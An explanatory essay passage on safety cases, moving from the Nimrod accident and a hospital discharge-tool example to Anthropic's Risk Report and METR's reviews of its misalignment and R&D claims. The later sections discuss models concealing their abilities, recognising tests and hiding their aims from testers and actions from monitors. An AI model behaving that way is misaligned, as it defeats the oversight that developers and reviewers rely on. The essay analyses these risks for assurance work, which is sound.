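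The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The safety case that contractors completed shortly before the accident should have exposed this danger. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

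A hospital could easily make a similar assumption. "A doctor checks every draft" sounds as reassuring as 30 years of flying, and a team that believes it may not look closely at what the doctor can miss.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who use the equipment help write them, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Habli and colleagues also accept that a safety case can turn into bureaucracy, but reply that its greatest strength is the habit of thinking openly about risk. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a habit of thinking is hard to inspect in the way a document can be. After any accident, somebody can also blame the wrong mindset instead of the method.

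Assurance 2.0 addresses Leveson's objection more directly by making the search for doubts part of building the safety case. It works less well if the same team writes both the claims and the doubts, because the team can choose doubts it already knows how to answer. The hospital would learn more by paying outsiders for each serious doubt they found.

Leveson also complained that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and that is still true. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible rather than because anyone has proved that they work. Proof would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare and industries differ. Certification against standards has much the same problem. Airliners are very safe, but nobody has compared them with airliners built without DO-178C.

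### How doubt accumulates

A reviewer can find every claim in a safety case convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer of the discharge case is this confident in each claim:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The hazard log is complete enough | 90% |
| 2. Medicines and allergies match the record | 95% |
| 3. The trial error rate is below the limit | 95% |
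| 4. The rate will hold in everyday use | 80% |
| 5. The hospital runs the tested version | 99% |
| 6. The hospital will stop if errors double | 90% |

If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six claims are true is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.58

The reviewer should therefore be only 58 percent confident that the whole argument holds. If the doubts aren't independent, the figure could range from 49 percent, if no two claims are ever false together, to 80 percent, if the other claims are false only when claim 4 is also false.

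The more claims an argument depends on, the less confident a reviewer can be that all of them are true. If the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of 20 independent claims, the chance that all are true is 36 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all 20, the reviewer would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each, and no one can reasonably be that sure of a judgment.

The 58 percent isn't the probability that the tool is safe. Even if claim 6 is false, the tool could work well for years if the hospital never needs to withdraw it. The figure also leaves out doubts nobody thought of, and the 80 percent for claim 4 is little more than a guess.

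The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. A much larger trial could at best make the reviewer certain of claim 3, which would raise the total from 58 to 61 percent. If the hospital instead watched how doctors check drafts on busy wards, and this raised confidence in claim 4 to 95 percent, the total would be 69 percent. The money is therefore better spent on claim 4, where the team had only guessed at the number, although teams naturally prefer to improve a number they can measure.

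Doubt shrinks when one claim backs up another. For example, if the model omits an allergy from its text, the locked field still shows it, so harm requires both the text and the field to fail. Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on this kind of backup because they can't use the context that makes the discharge case manageable.

### Models with no single intended use

The discharge case names a hospital, a type of ward and a doctor who knows the patient. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify the setting in this detail, because customers use the same model to draft letters, write software and plan holidays. Habli and colleagues explain that safety arguments for these models have therefore shifted from where the model is used to what it can do. The developer asks whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or escape human control, regardless of who is using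 it.

Habli and colleagues offer a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) template for such arguments, adapted from work by Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that its trained behaviour or outside control reduces the risk. They note that research on these arguments is at an early stage and that the arguments have had no independent scrutiny.

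This sort of argument is of little use to the hospital, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon can still leave out a patient's allergy. The hospital has to write its own safety case, and the developer's case can support at most a few claims in it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the company that makes the Claude models, is a detailed example of an argument about general-purpose models. It runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to it, and considers three kinds of catastrophic risk. The first is misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic supports its assessment of this risk with eight claims, shortened here:

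1. The models probably don't have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
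7. Anthropic has considered enough threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Claim 7 plays the same role in the argument as the claim that the hospital's hazard log is complete, and is just as hard to prove. The other claims use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which shows how much the argument depends on judgment. Anthropic also lists doubts about its own argument. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

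Some of the claims back each other up, because unnoticed misalignment leads to a catastrophe only if the safeguards fail too. But the two failures may not be independent, since a model that could hide its aims from testers might also be able to hide its actions from the monitors. Limited ability protects against both failures, because a model that is bad at deception can't hide its aims or its actions. The argument therefore depends heavily on Claim 1.

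METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view in its October 2026 review of this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk from models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

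The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. A safety engineer would find this worrying, because the one reason they trusted gets weaker as models become more capable. If the hospital's reviewer said the discharge tool was safe mainly because few doctors used it yet, the hospital would need a better argument before extending it to more wards.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, partly because those models could do so little. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

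The same article describes how a fixed component can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Nothing in the article suggests that the filters were faulty. But the claim "filters screen every conversation" in a safety case would have been false for those 11 months, however well the filters had done in tests. The hospital could make the same mistake if its fingerprint check ran on every ward computer except the ones in a new building.

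Developers can also come to rely on judgment when measurements stop being informative. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's tests of autonomous AI research. In February, the company concluded that they could not yet do such research autonomously, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that AI could substantially speed up research, and so increase the risk, well before it could do all of the work.

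METR's review of misalignment was a fairly light test. It used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

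Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. Anthropic's eight claims are at least structured, but it is hard to say what would disprove "somewhat likely to be mitigated". By contrast, the discharge case's third claim would fail if reviewers found 20 serious errors in 1,000 summaries.

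Medical device makers also keep evidence confidential, but the FDA can read it and refuse to let the product onto the market. METR could only publish its disagreement, with the evidence redacted.
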